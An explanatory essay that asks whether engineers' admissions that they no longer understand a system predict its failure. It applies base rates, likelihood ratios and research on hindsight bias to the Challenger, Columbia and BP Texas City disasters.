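# Do Engineers' Admissions That They No Longer Understand a System Predict Its Failure?

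## What it would mean for engineers' admissions to predict failure

Engineers who build or run large technical systems sometimes say that they no longer understand them. They say so in memos, internal chats, code comments and staff surveys, and investigators often find such statements on file after an accident. These admissions are a form of practitioner testimony, which is anything that the people who build or run a system say about its condition. Engineers volunteer some of this testimony, for example in an unrequested memo or a resignation letter. The rest is elicited testimony, given in response to a survey, an interview or a request for an estimate. Admissions of lost understanding predict failure if the systems they describe later fail more often than comparable systems whose engineers made no such admission. Even an exact memo from one failed system cannot show this.

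Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984, expanded 1999), a sociologist's study of high-risk technologies, includes an early example from the chemical industry. An engineer had presented a paper on a catastrophic failure at his own plant. The operating procedure there was based on the assumption that lowering the fuel gas pressure would directly change a temperature that the operators watched. The staff learned afterwards that this did not hold at all pressures, so an operator who relied on the temperature could easily misjudge how far to reduce the pressure. In the discussion of the paper, another participant said that older plants were no easier. "We struggle to control it," he said, and added, "I don't think anybody is sophisticated enough to operate the plant safely." Testing whether his remark predicted failure would require following the plants he had in mind for some years, along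 with plants whose engineers had no such doubts.

Accident reports tend to call any worry that someone voiced beforehand a warning, which covers at least three different statements. "I cannot explain what this does" is an admission of lost understanding, meaning that the speaker or the whole team can no longer explain or predict the system's behaviour. "This part is defective" reports a known defect and requires considerable understanding, since the speaker can name the part and usually how it will fail. "We are being rushed" is a complaint about pressure, which describes the organisation and may not mention the machine at all.

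The best-known memo from before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania reported a defect. As Perrow recounts in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at another utility, had worked out how a leak in this type of reactor could raise the pressure in one vessel while lowering it in the core, and how operators who watched the wrong reading might then cut back the emergency cooling water. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had his analysis sixteen months before operators did just that. Michelson worried because he understood the reactor well. Most of the memos engineers wrote about the space shuttle Challenger's booster seals before its loss in 1986 also concerned a fault they could name.

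Someone who doubts a report of a defect can inspect the part, but an admission of lost understanding offers nothing so definite to inspect, which makes it easy to set aside and hard to refute. Complaints about pressure have a different weakness. Sidney Dekker, a researcher on aviation safety, argues in *Why we need new accident models* that every organisation doing safety-critical work must both stay safe and stay in business, and that no system escapes the resulting pressure. If he is right, people will complain of pressure nearly everywhere, whether or not their organisation has accidents.

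### Why lost understanding might matter

Perrow's theory gives a reason to take admissions of incomprehension seriously. He developed it after being asked in 1979 for a paper on Three Mile Island. It rests on two properties of systems, one of which is interactive complexity, his term for parts affecting one another in ways that operators neither expect nor can readily see. *Normal Accidents* illustrates this with a tanker that grazed a sunken wreck near New Orleans. The wreck happened to cut the hull where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, ran through the packing around a shaft into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded. Nobody had designed a connection between the hull plating and the engine room air, and the crew had no way of knowing that one existed.

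Tight coupling is Perrow's term for processes that follow one another so fast or so rigidly that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow notes that the steam generators in the Three Mile Island design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with fifteen or thirty minutes in other firms' designs. Where both properties are present, he argues, small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw and nobody can interrupt. He calls the result a "normal accident" because it arises from the nature of the system, although such accidents are rare.

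If accidents of this sort arise from connections that nobody has listed, even a complete register of known defects will omit those connections. An engineer who says that the system behaves in ways she cannot explain may be reporting the property that Perrow blames for such accidents. This is a reason to treat her statement differently from a defect report.

Perrow's theory also limits what such admissions can predict. Complexity without tight coupling seldom leads to disaster. Perrow's own example of a complex, loosely coupled organisation is a university, where a professor's admission that nobody understands how the place works predicts very little. Partial ignorance is also common. Perrow writes that in industries that transform materials, such as chemicals, "we generally know what works, but sometimes do not know why". If engineers at most chemical plants could truthfully say this, an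 admission from one of them is little evidence that their plant is more likely to fail than the others.

People in a normal accident rarely notice that they no longer understand the system. They assume that something familiar is happening and act on that assumption. When a pressure spike appeared at Three Mile Island, the operators blamed a faulty instrument, which was reasonable because instruments were in fact failing. A team can lose its understanding of a system without noticing, and then it will make no admission.

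People's understanding of a system can also decline over its life. The expanded edition of *Normal Accidents* cites research on oil refineries by Frederick Wolf and colleagues, who found that the largest and most complex refineries in their sample were also the oldest, at about seventy years. Successive staffs had added, linked and replaced processes over a period much longer than anyone working there could remember.

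The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur had described a similar loss in software. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the understanding that programmers build up, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, by which he meant, following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, the knowledge that lets a person do a thing and also explain it, defend it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece of code corresponds to and why each piece is as it is, and can see how a requested change fits the existing program.

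His main evidence was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A second group set out to extend it, with the full program text, the design notes and personal advice from the group that had built it. Several times the second group proposed additions that ignored capabilities the compiler's structure already provided and its documentation discussed at length. The builders saw the mistake at once and offered simpler solutions. Later programmers worked on the compiler without that advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

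Naur concluded that a program dies when the team holding its theory breaks up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, and its death shows only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Programmers now use the term cognitive debt for a related gap, between what a team understands of its software and what it needs to understand, often because an AI system wrote the code. On Naur's account, an admission of lost understanding bears mostly on what will happen when someone next alters the system or when conditions around it change, so a long period without failure after the admission does not refute it. Naur had only a couple of cases, from his own experience or from people with first-hand contact, and he did not count failures. The compiler case also raises the same difficulty as the pressure spike, because the second group was able and highly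 motivated but did not know what it was missing until the builders pointed it out.

### The dispute over warnings

Scholars of disaster disagree about whether anyone can recognise warnings in time. The British sociologist Barry Turner made the classic case that people can. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), he examined the public inquiries into three major disasters and found that all involved rigid institutional beliefs, "decoy" problems that drew attention away from the real hazard, and neglect of outsiders' complaints. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he drew on 84 British accident reports to argue that disasters have an incubation period, sometimes of years, in which events that contradict the official picture of the hazard accumulate without anyone acting on them. He hedged the claim more than his followers sometimes do, writing that some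 forewarning is "potentially" available and some avoiding action is "notionally" possible.

The organisational scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe turned the hopeful answer into practical advice. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), they urged organisations to treat a small anomaly as a possible symptom of trouble in the whole system, to respond strongly to weak signals, and to let whoever knows most about a problem make the decisions, regardless of rank. Under this advice, a junior engineer who says "I don't know why it does that" would be heard without having to identify a fault. Their work is part of high reliability theory, which looks for the habits of organisations that perform dependably under hard conditions, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. In *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), the sociologist of technology John Downer groups this tradition with Turner's work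 because both assume that disasters give signs an organisation could in principle recognise beforehand. Turner started with disasters and the reliability researchers with organisations that rarely had them, so neither approach establishes how often the same signs occur in both kinds of case.

Perrow wrote in 1981 that a normal accident has "signals which provide warnings only in retrospect". Complex plants produce many alarms, deviations and cautionary reports, and these always outnumber accidents. At the time, utilities were sending the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about 2,000 reports a year of events that might affect safety, and the commission had no reasonable system for analysing them. During the Three Mile Island accident, so many alarms were sounding that the operators had to switch some off. Downer argues that before a normal accident, nothing distinguishes the events that will matter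 from the many other irregularities that a working system tolerates, so they seem significant only in hindsight.

Perrow's own evidence supports this less well than he suggests. Besides Michelson's analysis, there was a memo from inside Babcock & Wilcox, the firm that built the reactor. In September 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cut back the cooling water in a similar accident, and a company engineer who investigated proposed warning every plant with the same equipment. His memo circulated for months. The manager who failed to act on it later denied any failure of communication and said the matter had been a low priority. Perrow thought he was right, because everyone had done their job and the priority looked wrong only afterwards. But two sets of engineers had described the sequence in writing beforehand, and one plant had already been through it. Perrow's account shows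 that the firm and the regulator could not rank this warning above the rest, which is a weaker claim than that no warning existed. Researchers could test it by checking whether some types of statement precede failure more often than others.

Heeding a good warning is not always simple. After the accident, Babcock & Wilcox quickly sent out the instructions its engineers had wanted. Several months later, following them proved dangerous at another plant, and the revised instructions were closer to the old practice.

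Perrow later confined his scepticism to a smaller set of accidents. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) attributed Chernobyl, Bhopal, the Exxon Valdez oil spill, BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and Fukushima to failures of management, and wrote that they were not normal accidents. By his definition, a normal accident can happen only in an organisation that tries very hard to be safe. The operator of the Fukushima plant had admitted that it knew of the earthquake and tsunami dangers and chose to ignore them. So Turner and Perrow disagree outright only about accidents in which everybody was trying to be safe. For the rest, both accept that somebody gave a warning. Neither set out to count how many equally serious warnings were not followed by an accident.

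### Counting warnings

Four terms are enough to put the question in numbers. The base rate is the share of all comparable systems that fail, whether or not anyone warned about them. A false alarm is a warning that no failure follows, and a miss is a failure that nobody warned about. The likelihood ratio measures how much more common warnings are before failures than where no failure follows. It is the share of failed systems that had a warning divided by the share of surviving systems that had one.

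In an invented population of 1,000 systems, 50 failed within some period. Engineers had complained about 40 of those 50 and about 380 of the 950 that did not fail.

| | Failed | Did not fail | Total | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 40 | 380 | 420 | 9.5% |
| No complaint | 10 | 570 | 580 | 1.7% |
| All systems | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5.0% |

Someone who received a complaint beforehand faced roughly a 10% chance that the system would fail, since only 40 of the 420 systems with complaints did. The other 380 complaints were false alarms, more than nine for every failure. An inquiry into the 50 failures will correctly report that warnings preceded 80% of them, and readers will probably conclude, mistakenly, that the organisations ignored something close to a forecast.

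The complaints still helped predict failure. Engineers had complained about 80% of the systems that failed and 40% of those that didn't, so the likelihood ratio is 2. The odds of failure before considering complaints are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A complaint doubles them to 2 to 19, which is 2 chances in 21, or 9.5%. Engineers had not complained about 20% of the systems that failed and 60% of those that didn't, so the absence of a complaint divides the odds by 3 and leaves a risk of 1.7%. Systems with complaints failed more than five times as often as systems without.

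Suppose instead that engineers complained about all 1,000 systems. An inquiry would find that warnings preceded 100% of failures, a more damning figure than before. But engineers would also have complained about every system that did not fail, so the likelihood ratio would be 1. A complaint would therefore leave a system's estimated chance of failure at the base rate of 5%.

A rarer statement can be a better predictor of failure even if it precedes fewer of the failures that an inquiry examines. Suppose engineers admit that they no longer understand 20 of the 50 systems that fail and 38 of the 950 that do not. An inquiry would find that an admission preceded only 40% of failures. But engineers made the same admission about only 4% of the systems that did not fail, so the likelihood ratio is 10, and about one in three of the systems with an admission fail (20 of 58). The other 30 failures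 occur without an admission. Finding out whether real admissions follow this pattern, or are more like the complaint that everybody makes, requires data on systems that did not fail as well as those that did.

Real investigations often leave out the comparison. Perrow discusses an article on mining deaths that reported that half of the dead had been in their jobs for less than a year. As he points out, we can't tell from this whether inexperience raises the risk of death unless we know what proportion of all miners were that new to their jobs.

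Misses matter as much as false alarms, and some come from systems that the engineers had good grounds for thinking they understood. In 1988 an eighteen-foot strip of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The designers had divided the skin into ten-inch panels, with straps around them to stop cracks from spreading, and had allowed for tears across two panels at once. Downer argues that their belief in this design was well founded but false, and he calls such a failure an epistemic accident. The engineers would presumably have said beforehand that they could explain how the fuselage would behave.

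Other misses happen because a troubling fact has become routine. Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed off California in 2000 after a screw mechanism in its tail wore out. According to Dekker, the interval between greasings had grown from the 300 to 350 flying hours that the manufacturer first recommended to about 2,550, in small steps that each seemed sensible. Mechanics greased the part at night, through openings barely big enough for a hand, and their measurements of wear varied widely from one check to the next. None of this appeared in incident reports, because it was a normal part of the job. Asking the mechanics directly how far they trusted the measurements might have brought it out, which is one reason to ask for testimony as well as wait for it.

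Whether a rise in risk from 5% to 9.5% calls for action depends on costs. If investigating a complaint would reliably prevent any coming failure, it is worth doing whenever it costs less than 9.5% of what a failure would cost. A day's review of each of the 420 systems might well meet that condition, though shutting them all down probably would not. Acting also doesn't require a precise forecast. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a reply to Perrow from safety engineering, points out that nobody has to predict every cause of a ship sinking to provide lifeboats. An engineer who admits to not understanding a system has predicted no particular failure, but the admission can still justify adding slack or a way to isolate one part from another.

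### Hindsight

Even a fair-minded investigator already knows what happened when deciding which old documents were warnings. Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to judge that it was foreseeable and that the warnings were clear. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured it in experiments published in 1975 and reprinted in 2003 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. In one experiment, students in Jerusalem read a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Twenty students who read only the passage put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average. Another twenty read the same passage with an added sentence saying that the British had won. When they estimated how likely each outcome had been in light of the passage, they put a British victory at 57.2%.

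Even a false report of an outcome raised students' estimates of its probability. Students falsely told that the Gurkhas had won put the probability of a Gurkha victory at 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those told no outcome. Across all the events and outcomes Fischhoff tested, naming an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 cases, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Another of Fischhoff's measurements matters more to someone reading a failed project's files. The students also rated how relevant each sentence of the passage was to the result, on a seven-point scale. One sentence recorded that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one class, the students who read no outcome gave it 4.28, those who read of a British victory 5.78, and those who read of a Gurkha victory 4.11. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on the attack on Pearl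 Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." An old memo can likewise seem more important to a reader who knows that the project failed.

Telling people to disregard the outcome helped little. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still rated it 9.2 points more likely than students who had not been told it. In a third, he asked them to guess the answers of other students who did not know the outcome, and the difference was 8.7 points. This third task is close to what an inquiry does when it judges what managers ought to have seen.

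FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one successful replication of this work and two failures. In 2021, Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment, in which people try to set aside what they know, with 890 participants and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025 did not reproduce the original finding. The exact figures from 1975 therefore deserve caution, although the successful replication tested the task most like an investigator's.

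A fair test of engineers' admissions must use statements dated before the failure. Readers who don't know which systems failed must sort these statements into admissions, defect reports and complaints about pressure. The same readers must also do this for comparable systems that kept running, whose files an accident inquiry seldom has reason to open.

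## The Space Shuttle: engineers' memos and risk estimates

The American space shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two of those flights killed everyone aboard. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003. Engineers had put their worries in writing before both accidents, and the inquiries published many of the documents with their dates. After Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman asked engineers for numerical estimates of the risk and examined parts of the shuttle that had not failed.

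### The joint and the early memos

Two solid-fuel boosters lifted the shuttle off the pad. Each was a stack of steel segments, joined by a tongue on the rim of one segment that fitted into a slot on the next. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sat in grooves in each joint to stop hot gas from escaping, and putty shielded them from the heat. At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap and seal it within a fraction of a second, with the second ring as a backup. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected the pressure to close the joint. A test in 1977 showed that the joint bent open instead, so the rings had to keep sealing the gap as it widened. Cold rubber is stiffer and fills a widening gap more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared sealing the joint with a cold ring to shoving a brick, rather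 than a sponge, into a crack.

NASA's own engineers objected first. In October 1977 Leon Ray, at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged. He then wrote two memos, in January 1978 and January 1979, which his branch chief signed. The first called for a correction to prevent "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo, according to its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

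Ray was reporting a known defect, but others at NASA admitted that they did not know something. NASA staff wrote in the agency's 1980 list of critical parts that "it is not known" whether the second ring would seal if the first failed after the pressure had built up. In January 1984 General James Abrahamson, who headed NASA's space flight office, wrote to Marshall's director that the agency was flying motors whose basic design and test results it did not understand well. His letter comes closer than any other document from before the accident to an admission of lost understanding, although NASA may never have understood the motors well in the first place. He did not mention the O-rings, and the next fifteen flights came back safely.

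### Boisjoly and Ebeling

In June 1985 Thiokol's engineers took apart a nozzle joint from a booster that had flown in April. The first O-ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the 0.090-inch maximum predicted by the company's model, and had begun to erode the second.

On 31 July Boisjoly sent a memo, reproduced in the Online Ethics Center's *Supporting Materials*, to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. He wrote that if the same thing happened in a joint between segments, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, because the second ring could not keep up as the metal parts moved apart. He feared that without a full-time team on the problem, they were "in jeopardy of losing a flight" and the launch pad as well. Although he did not mention cold, he named the part, how it would fail and the consequence, so this too was a defect report.

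Boisjoly's supervisor stamped the memo "company private", and few people saw it until Boisjoly read it to the commission in February 1986. In a later account on the Online Ethics Center site, however, he quotes his notebook entry for 15 August 1985, which records that the memo "finally got some response" and that the official team had met that day. A similar warning had reached NASA headquarters a week before his memo. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Richard Cook, who worked on the shuttle's budget, wrote to his superior on 23 July that potential failure of the seals was compromising flight safety.

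Bob Ebeling, who managed the booster's ignition system at Thiokol, opened a report of 1 October 1985 with the word "HELP!" Most of the rest concerned organisational problems. He wrote that the seal team was "constantly being delayed by every possible means", had only eight to ten committed engineers, and was producing more paperwork than data. By December he was telling the rest of the team that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. When a commissioner asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." His daughter Leslie recalls that he predicted a "catastrophic event" on the morning of the launch (The Public's Radio, *40 years after Challenger lingering guilt and lessons learned*). She may well be right, but a memory from decades later is weaker evidence of a forecast than a dated memo.

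### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F at launch time. The coldest launch so far had been in January 1985, when the seals were at 53°F. After that launch, the grease between the two sealing rings in one joint was jet black along a 110-degree arc. On the evening of the 27th, Thiokol's engineers held a telephone conference with Marshall's managers, and Lund presented the engineers' recommendation not to launch below 53°F.

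Boisjoly could explain why cold should slow the seal, and some bench tests supported him. At 100°F a ring had stayed in contact with the separating metal, at 75°F it had lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. But he could not give a probability of failure or a temperature at which the joint would fail. When people on the line asked him to quantify his concern, he told the Rogers Commission, "I said I couldn't." Someone pointed out that a flight launched at 75°F had also had soot behind a ring. Lund later summed up the engineers' position as "we just don't know how much further we can go".

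The engineers' case had begun in July with a defect they could describe, but by that night it depended on admitting that they did not know how the defect would behave in such cold. George Hardy, a senior Marshall manager, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's people left the line to confer. A senior vice president told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and after about half an hour four managers reversed the recommendation. Lund later explained that they had slipped into trying to show that the booster would fail: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Feynman, who sat on the commission, told Boisjoly that such a proof was impossible, since five of the joints had held.

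When the conference resumed, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The two officials above Marshall in the launch decision did not hear of the dispute before the launch.

The engineers had better evidence than they presented. The managers that night considered only the flights with damaged seals, which showed no pattern between 53°F and 75°F. The commission added the undamaged flights. Gas had damaged seals between segments on only three of the twenty flights at 66°F or warmer, but on all four flights at 63°F or colder. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage only about once in 300 times. The commission drew its dividing line after seeing the data, so the evidence is weaker than those odds suggest. Leaving out the undamaged flights was the same mistake Perrow found in the article on mining deaths.

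### Whether the warning was plain

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's records for years and concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the danger had not been obvious to the people involved. Some signals were mixed, because flights with undamaged seals followed flights with damaged ones. Others were weak, because the cold of January 1985 seemed a freak event, which Thiokol described as the worst temperature change in Florida's history. By late 1985 damage had become routine, since eight of that year's nine flights had it and all nine crews returned safely.

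Vaughan called the underlying process the normalization of deviance. A group finds evidence that departs from what its design predicts, finds a technical reason to accept it, and then judges the next departure against the one it accepted. The shuttle's designers had expected no heat to reach the rings. After gas burned 0.053 inches off one in 1981, Thiokol calculated that the loss could never exceed 0.090 inches and showed in a laboratory that a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. Damage below that limit then counted as normal. When the 0.171-inch loss exceeded the limit, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, formally barred further launches until someone dealt with the problem, then waived the bar for every later flight, including Challenger's.

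The engineers' paperwork partly supports her. In August 1985, less than three weeks after Boisjoly's memo, Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that the seal problem was critical but that it was "safe to continue flying". Allan McDonald of Thiokol, who argued against the launch in January 1986, had asked NASA the month before to close its file on the O-ring problem. His colleague Brian Russell, who had drafted the case for closing it, told the commission's chairman that he did so "because I was asked to do it."

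*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the commission's harsher verdict as a failure to prevent "a predictable accident". Feynman agreed, writing in his appendix to the commission's report that erosion was "a clue that something was wrong" and that a string of safe flights was no more reassuring than surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

Both views fit the documents because they concern different predictions. The danger was clear without hindsight, since NASA had recorded in its December 1982 list of critical parts that a leak at one of these joints could destroy the shuttle and its crew. It was much less clear which flight would fail. The five shuttle flights between Boisjoly's memo and Challenger's last launch all returned. The commission also judged that the top officials would very probably have stopped the launch if they had known all the facts. Some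 of its evidence was testimony that managers gave after seven people had died, when hindsight bias would have been strongest.

A bigger gap is that the commission searched the booster's files because the booster had failed, and did not count how many equally stern memos engineers had written about other parts.

### Feynman's estimates

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman concluded that if a main engine had failed instead of a solid rocket booster, an inquiry would have found the same slack attention to faults. The original rule required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the time that NASA would allow in service. After inspectors found cracks in turbine blades, a new rule capped the blades at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, the time at which the earliest crack had turned up. Feynman saw no such decline in standards for the shuttle's software,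 which an independent group tested as a sceptical customer would.

Standards had slipped for two components. One later caused the loss of a shuttle, but the other, the main engines, never did. Slipping standards therefore do not always end in disaster, though two components are far too few to calculate a likelihood ratio.

In his memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988), Feynman also describes asking three Marshall engineers and their manager, Judson Lovingood, to write down the chance that an engine failure would keep a flight from being completed. Two of the engineers' answers came to about 1 in 200, one of them written as a soap slogan, "99 44/100% pure", and the third was 1 in 300. Lovingood wrote that he could not quantify it, but when Feynman pressed him, he said 1 in 100,000. Everyone wrote an answer before anyone spoke, so the engineers could not adjust theirs to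 match their manager's. Everyone in the room also answered, worried or not, whereas memos come only from people worried enough to write one.

Feynman's appendix has further estimates, which cover different kinds of failure.

| Who gave the estimate | What might fail | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Working engineers, at the high end | Whole shuttle, with loss of life | about 1 in 100 per flight |
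| NASA management | Whole shuttle, with loss of life | 1 in 100,000 per flight |
| Independent engineer advising NASA | Main engines | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | Main engines | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the engines' maker | Main engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | Main engines | 1 in 100,000 |

NASA lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. That rate is close to the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and more than a thousand times management's. Feynman noted that at management's rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

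The comparison is slightly biased in the engineers' favor, because Challenger had already been lost when Feynman asked them. A fairer test uses the 110 later flights, of which one failed. That result is over 300 times as likely with a risk of 1 in 100 as with a risk of 1 in 100,000, so the engineers' figure still fits the flight record much better.

The engine estimates are harder to check against the flight record, because the engines caused neither loss. Challenger's booster joint leaked, and foam from the fuel tank broke Columbia's wing. If the engines had a 1 in 300 chance of ruining a flight, 135 flights would pass without such a failure about 64% of the time. The lack of an engine-caused loss is therefore only weak evidence for management's 1 in 100,000 over the Marshall engineers' 1 in 300. The engineers also disagreed with each other, and not all of them were pessimistic. Rocketdyne's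 estimate was about 33 times lower than Marshall's.

Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, estimated booster risk from the records of nearly 2,900 rocket flights, which included 121 failures, or about 1 in 24. Feynman estimated that mature rockets might fail 1 time in 50, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Over the whole programme, one booster in 270 failed, which is between those last two figures. For this component, the failure rate of other rockets gave a good forecast without relying on anyone's private doubts.

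### Columbia and the message Rocha did not send

About 81 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam weighing about 1.7 pounds came off the fuel tank and hit the left wing at more than 500 miles an hour. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of where the foam hit. In a teaching case on the accident, NASA (2011) notes that this was the seventh known loss of foam from that part of the tank; the shuttle had landed after each of the previous six.

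The Debris Assessment Team, a group of more than thirty engineers, had to estimate the damage. They used a formula called Crater, which earlier engineers had calibrated on debris of about three cubic inches. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) estimated that the foam was about 400 times that volume. The engineer who ran the calculation had used Crater only twice before and had reservations about using it here.

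Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the shuttle's heat protection, helped lead the team. On Sunday 19 January he asked by e-mail whether the crew would be inspecting the wing, and nobody answered. On Tuesday, with the whole team's support, he asked his own managers to "petition (beg)" for pictures from outside NASA, which in practice meant military telescopes or satellites. "Without better images it will be very difficult to even bound the problem," he wrote, and the answers might range from acceptable to "horrible". He was admitting that the team could not tell what condition the wing was in and asking for a fairly cheap way to find out, but he did not predict that it would fail.

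Two other requests for images were already being made through other channels. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* describes what happened to them. Linda Ham, who chaired the group of managers running the mission, asked several colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for images. They said no, and she never asked the team analysing the strike. On Wednesday morning NASA cancelled its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it. According to notes the board obtained, Ham said that even if they saw damage, they could do nothing about it.

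Rocha then wrote a message that called the decision "bordering on irresponsible". As quoted in *Email message shows shuttle engineer's concern* (2003), he cited the NASA posters that read "If it's not safe, say so" and added, "Yes, it's that serious." He printed the message and showed it to a colleague but did not send it, explaining later that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. A count of the warnings that reached Ham that week would therefore omit the strongest one. Two days later the team told managers that it saw no "safety of flight" issue, and it mentioned its uncertainties but did not stress them.

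In *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown*, Rocha (2011) gives his own account of why the engineers' worry was not passed on. Nobody was clearly in charge of the team. Managers wanted proof that the shuttle was unsafe, as they had in 1986, and he cites Vaughan on the belief that foam was harmless because shuttles had always landed after earlier strikes. He also describes a "Rocha filter": colleagues thought he overstated problems, so they discounted what he said. He does not say how often his earlier warnings had been false alarms.

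He was right that the team did not understand the damage, though he was wrong about where it was. By his own account, he worried mainly in the mission's last week that an overheated tyre would explode, but hot gas entered through a hole in the wing's leading edge. He now thinks the team could have found the real problem with a short calculation from the foam's mass and speed, which gives a force of thousands of pounds on a panel that could not withstand it.

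After the accident, NASA gave its engineering directorate a seat on the mission management team and put out forms at meetings so that people could disagree anonymously. Rocha wrote that by 2011 managers were inviting dissent less than they had just after the accident, and that one had to be "quite assertive."

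## BP Texas City: a staff survey two months before an explosion

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower while restarting a unit. The excess liquid ran into a drum whose stack was open to the air. According to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, or CSB (2025), the drum also overfilled, and liquid shot out of the stack and exploded. The explosion killed 15 people in or near temporary trailers and injured 180.

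Rodney Rocha never sent his strongest message about Columbia, but managers at Texas City did read their staff's views two months before the explosion. The refinery's head had asked for those views, and consultants had written them up.

### What the workers said

The CSB, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes the survey in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007). Don Parus, who ran the refinery, commissioned it in late 2004 to learn the "brutal facts" about its management, culture and behaviour. Consultants from the Telos Group surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people, 69 of them supervisors. They delivered their report in January 2005.

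They found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", which they linked to the poor mechanical condition of the operating units. Workers blamed most accidents on understaffing and pressure to keep producing. Workers also described many dangerous conditions that persisted after being pointed out because "the unit cannot come down now", and thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about explosions. The trade magazine article *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture*, published by ISHN, quotes one worker complaining that BP asked staff to "manage seat belts but disregard the things that can kill you". Another worker wrote, "This place is set up for a catastrophic failure," according to a CBS broadcast summarised in ISHN's *BP's own experts knew of risks at Texas plant* (2006).

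Most of this testimony was about disrepair, cost-cutting and fear, and hardly any of it was an admission of lost understanding. The closest findings are a remark that some errors happened because supervisors lacked "resident knowledge of the unit", and complaints about poor training. Even these were mostly about gaps in other people's knowledge.

Yet the staff had lost some understanding, or had never had it. BP's own investigators later reported a "general inability to see key process risks" among managers and workers. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the tower had risen above the range of its level gauge in more than three-quarters of startups, and in nearly half it had stayed there for over an hour. The workers correctly feared a catastrophe, but operators did not report these high levels, and the problem does not appear in any of the survey findings that the CSB lists.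 Overfilling had presumably become routine, as the awkward greasing had for Alaska Airlines' mechanics.

### What managers did

Parus and his team accepted the findings, and he called the evidence "strong and clear". In late 2004, BP's refining executives had told the site to aim for a 25% budget cut in 2005. Parus argued that this was too deep and got less than half of the cut restored. In February 2005, the refinery's managers presented the survey's main findings to two BP vice presidents in Houston, including the workers' concerns about budget cuts and the state of the equipment. The managers asked for another $41 million, to come from the 2006 budget.

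Meanwhile, forecasts inside the refinery became more specific. On 20 February the safety manager wrote in an e-mail, "I truly believe that we are on the verge of something bigger happening." A business plan dated 15 March, eight days before the tower overflowed, warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

Anyone who knew the site's history could have made the second of these forecasts, of another death, without consulting the workers. A presentation to supervisors in November 2004 had included photographs of 23 workers killed at the site since 1974, or about three every four years. If deaths came singly and at random at that rate, about two out of three 18-month periods would have at least one. Deaths sometimes came in clusters, which lowers the figure. Three people had died in 2004 alone. The safety manager's e-mail went further, since the CSB takes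 "something bigger" to mean a catastrophe.

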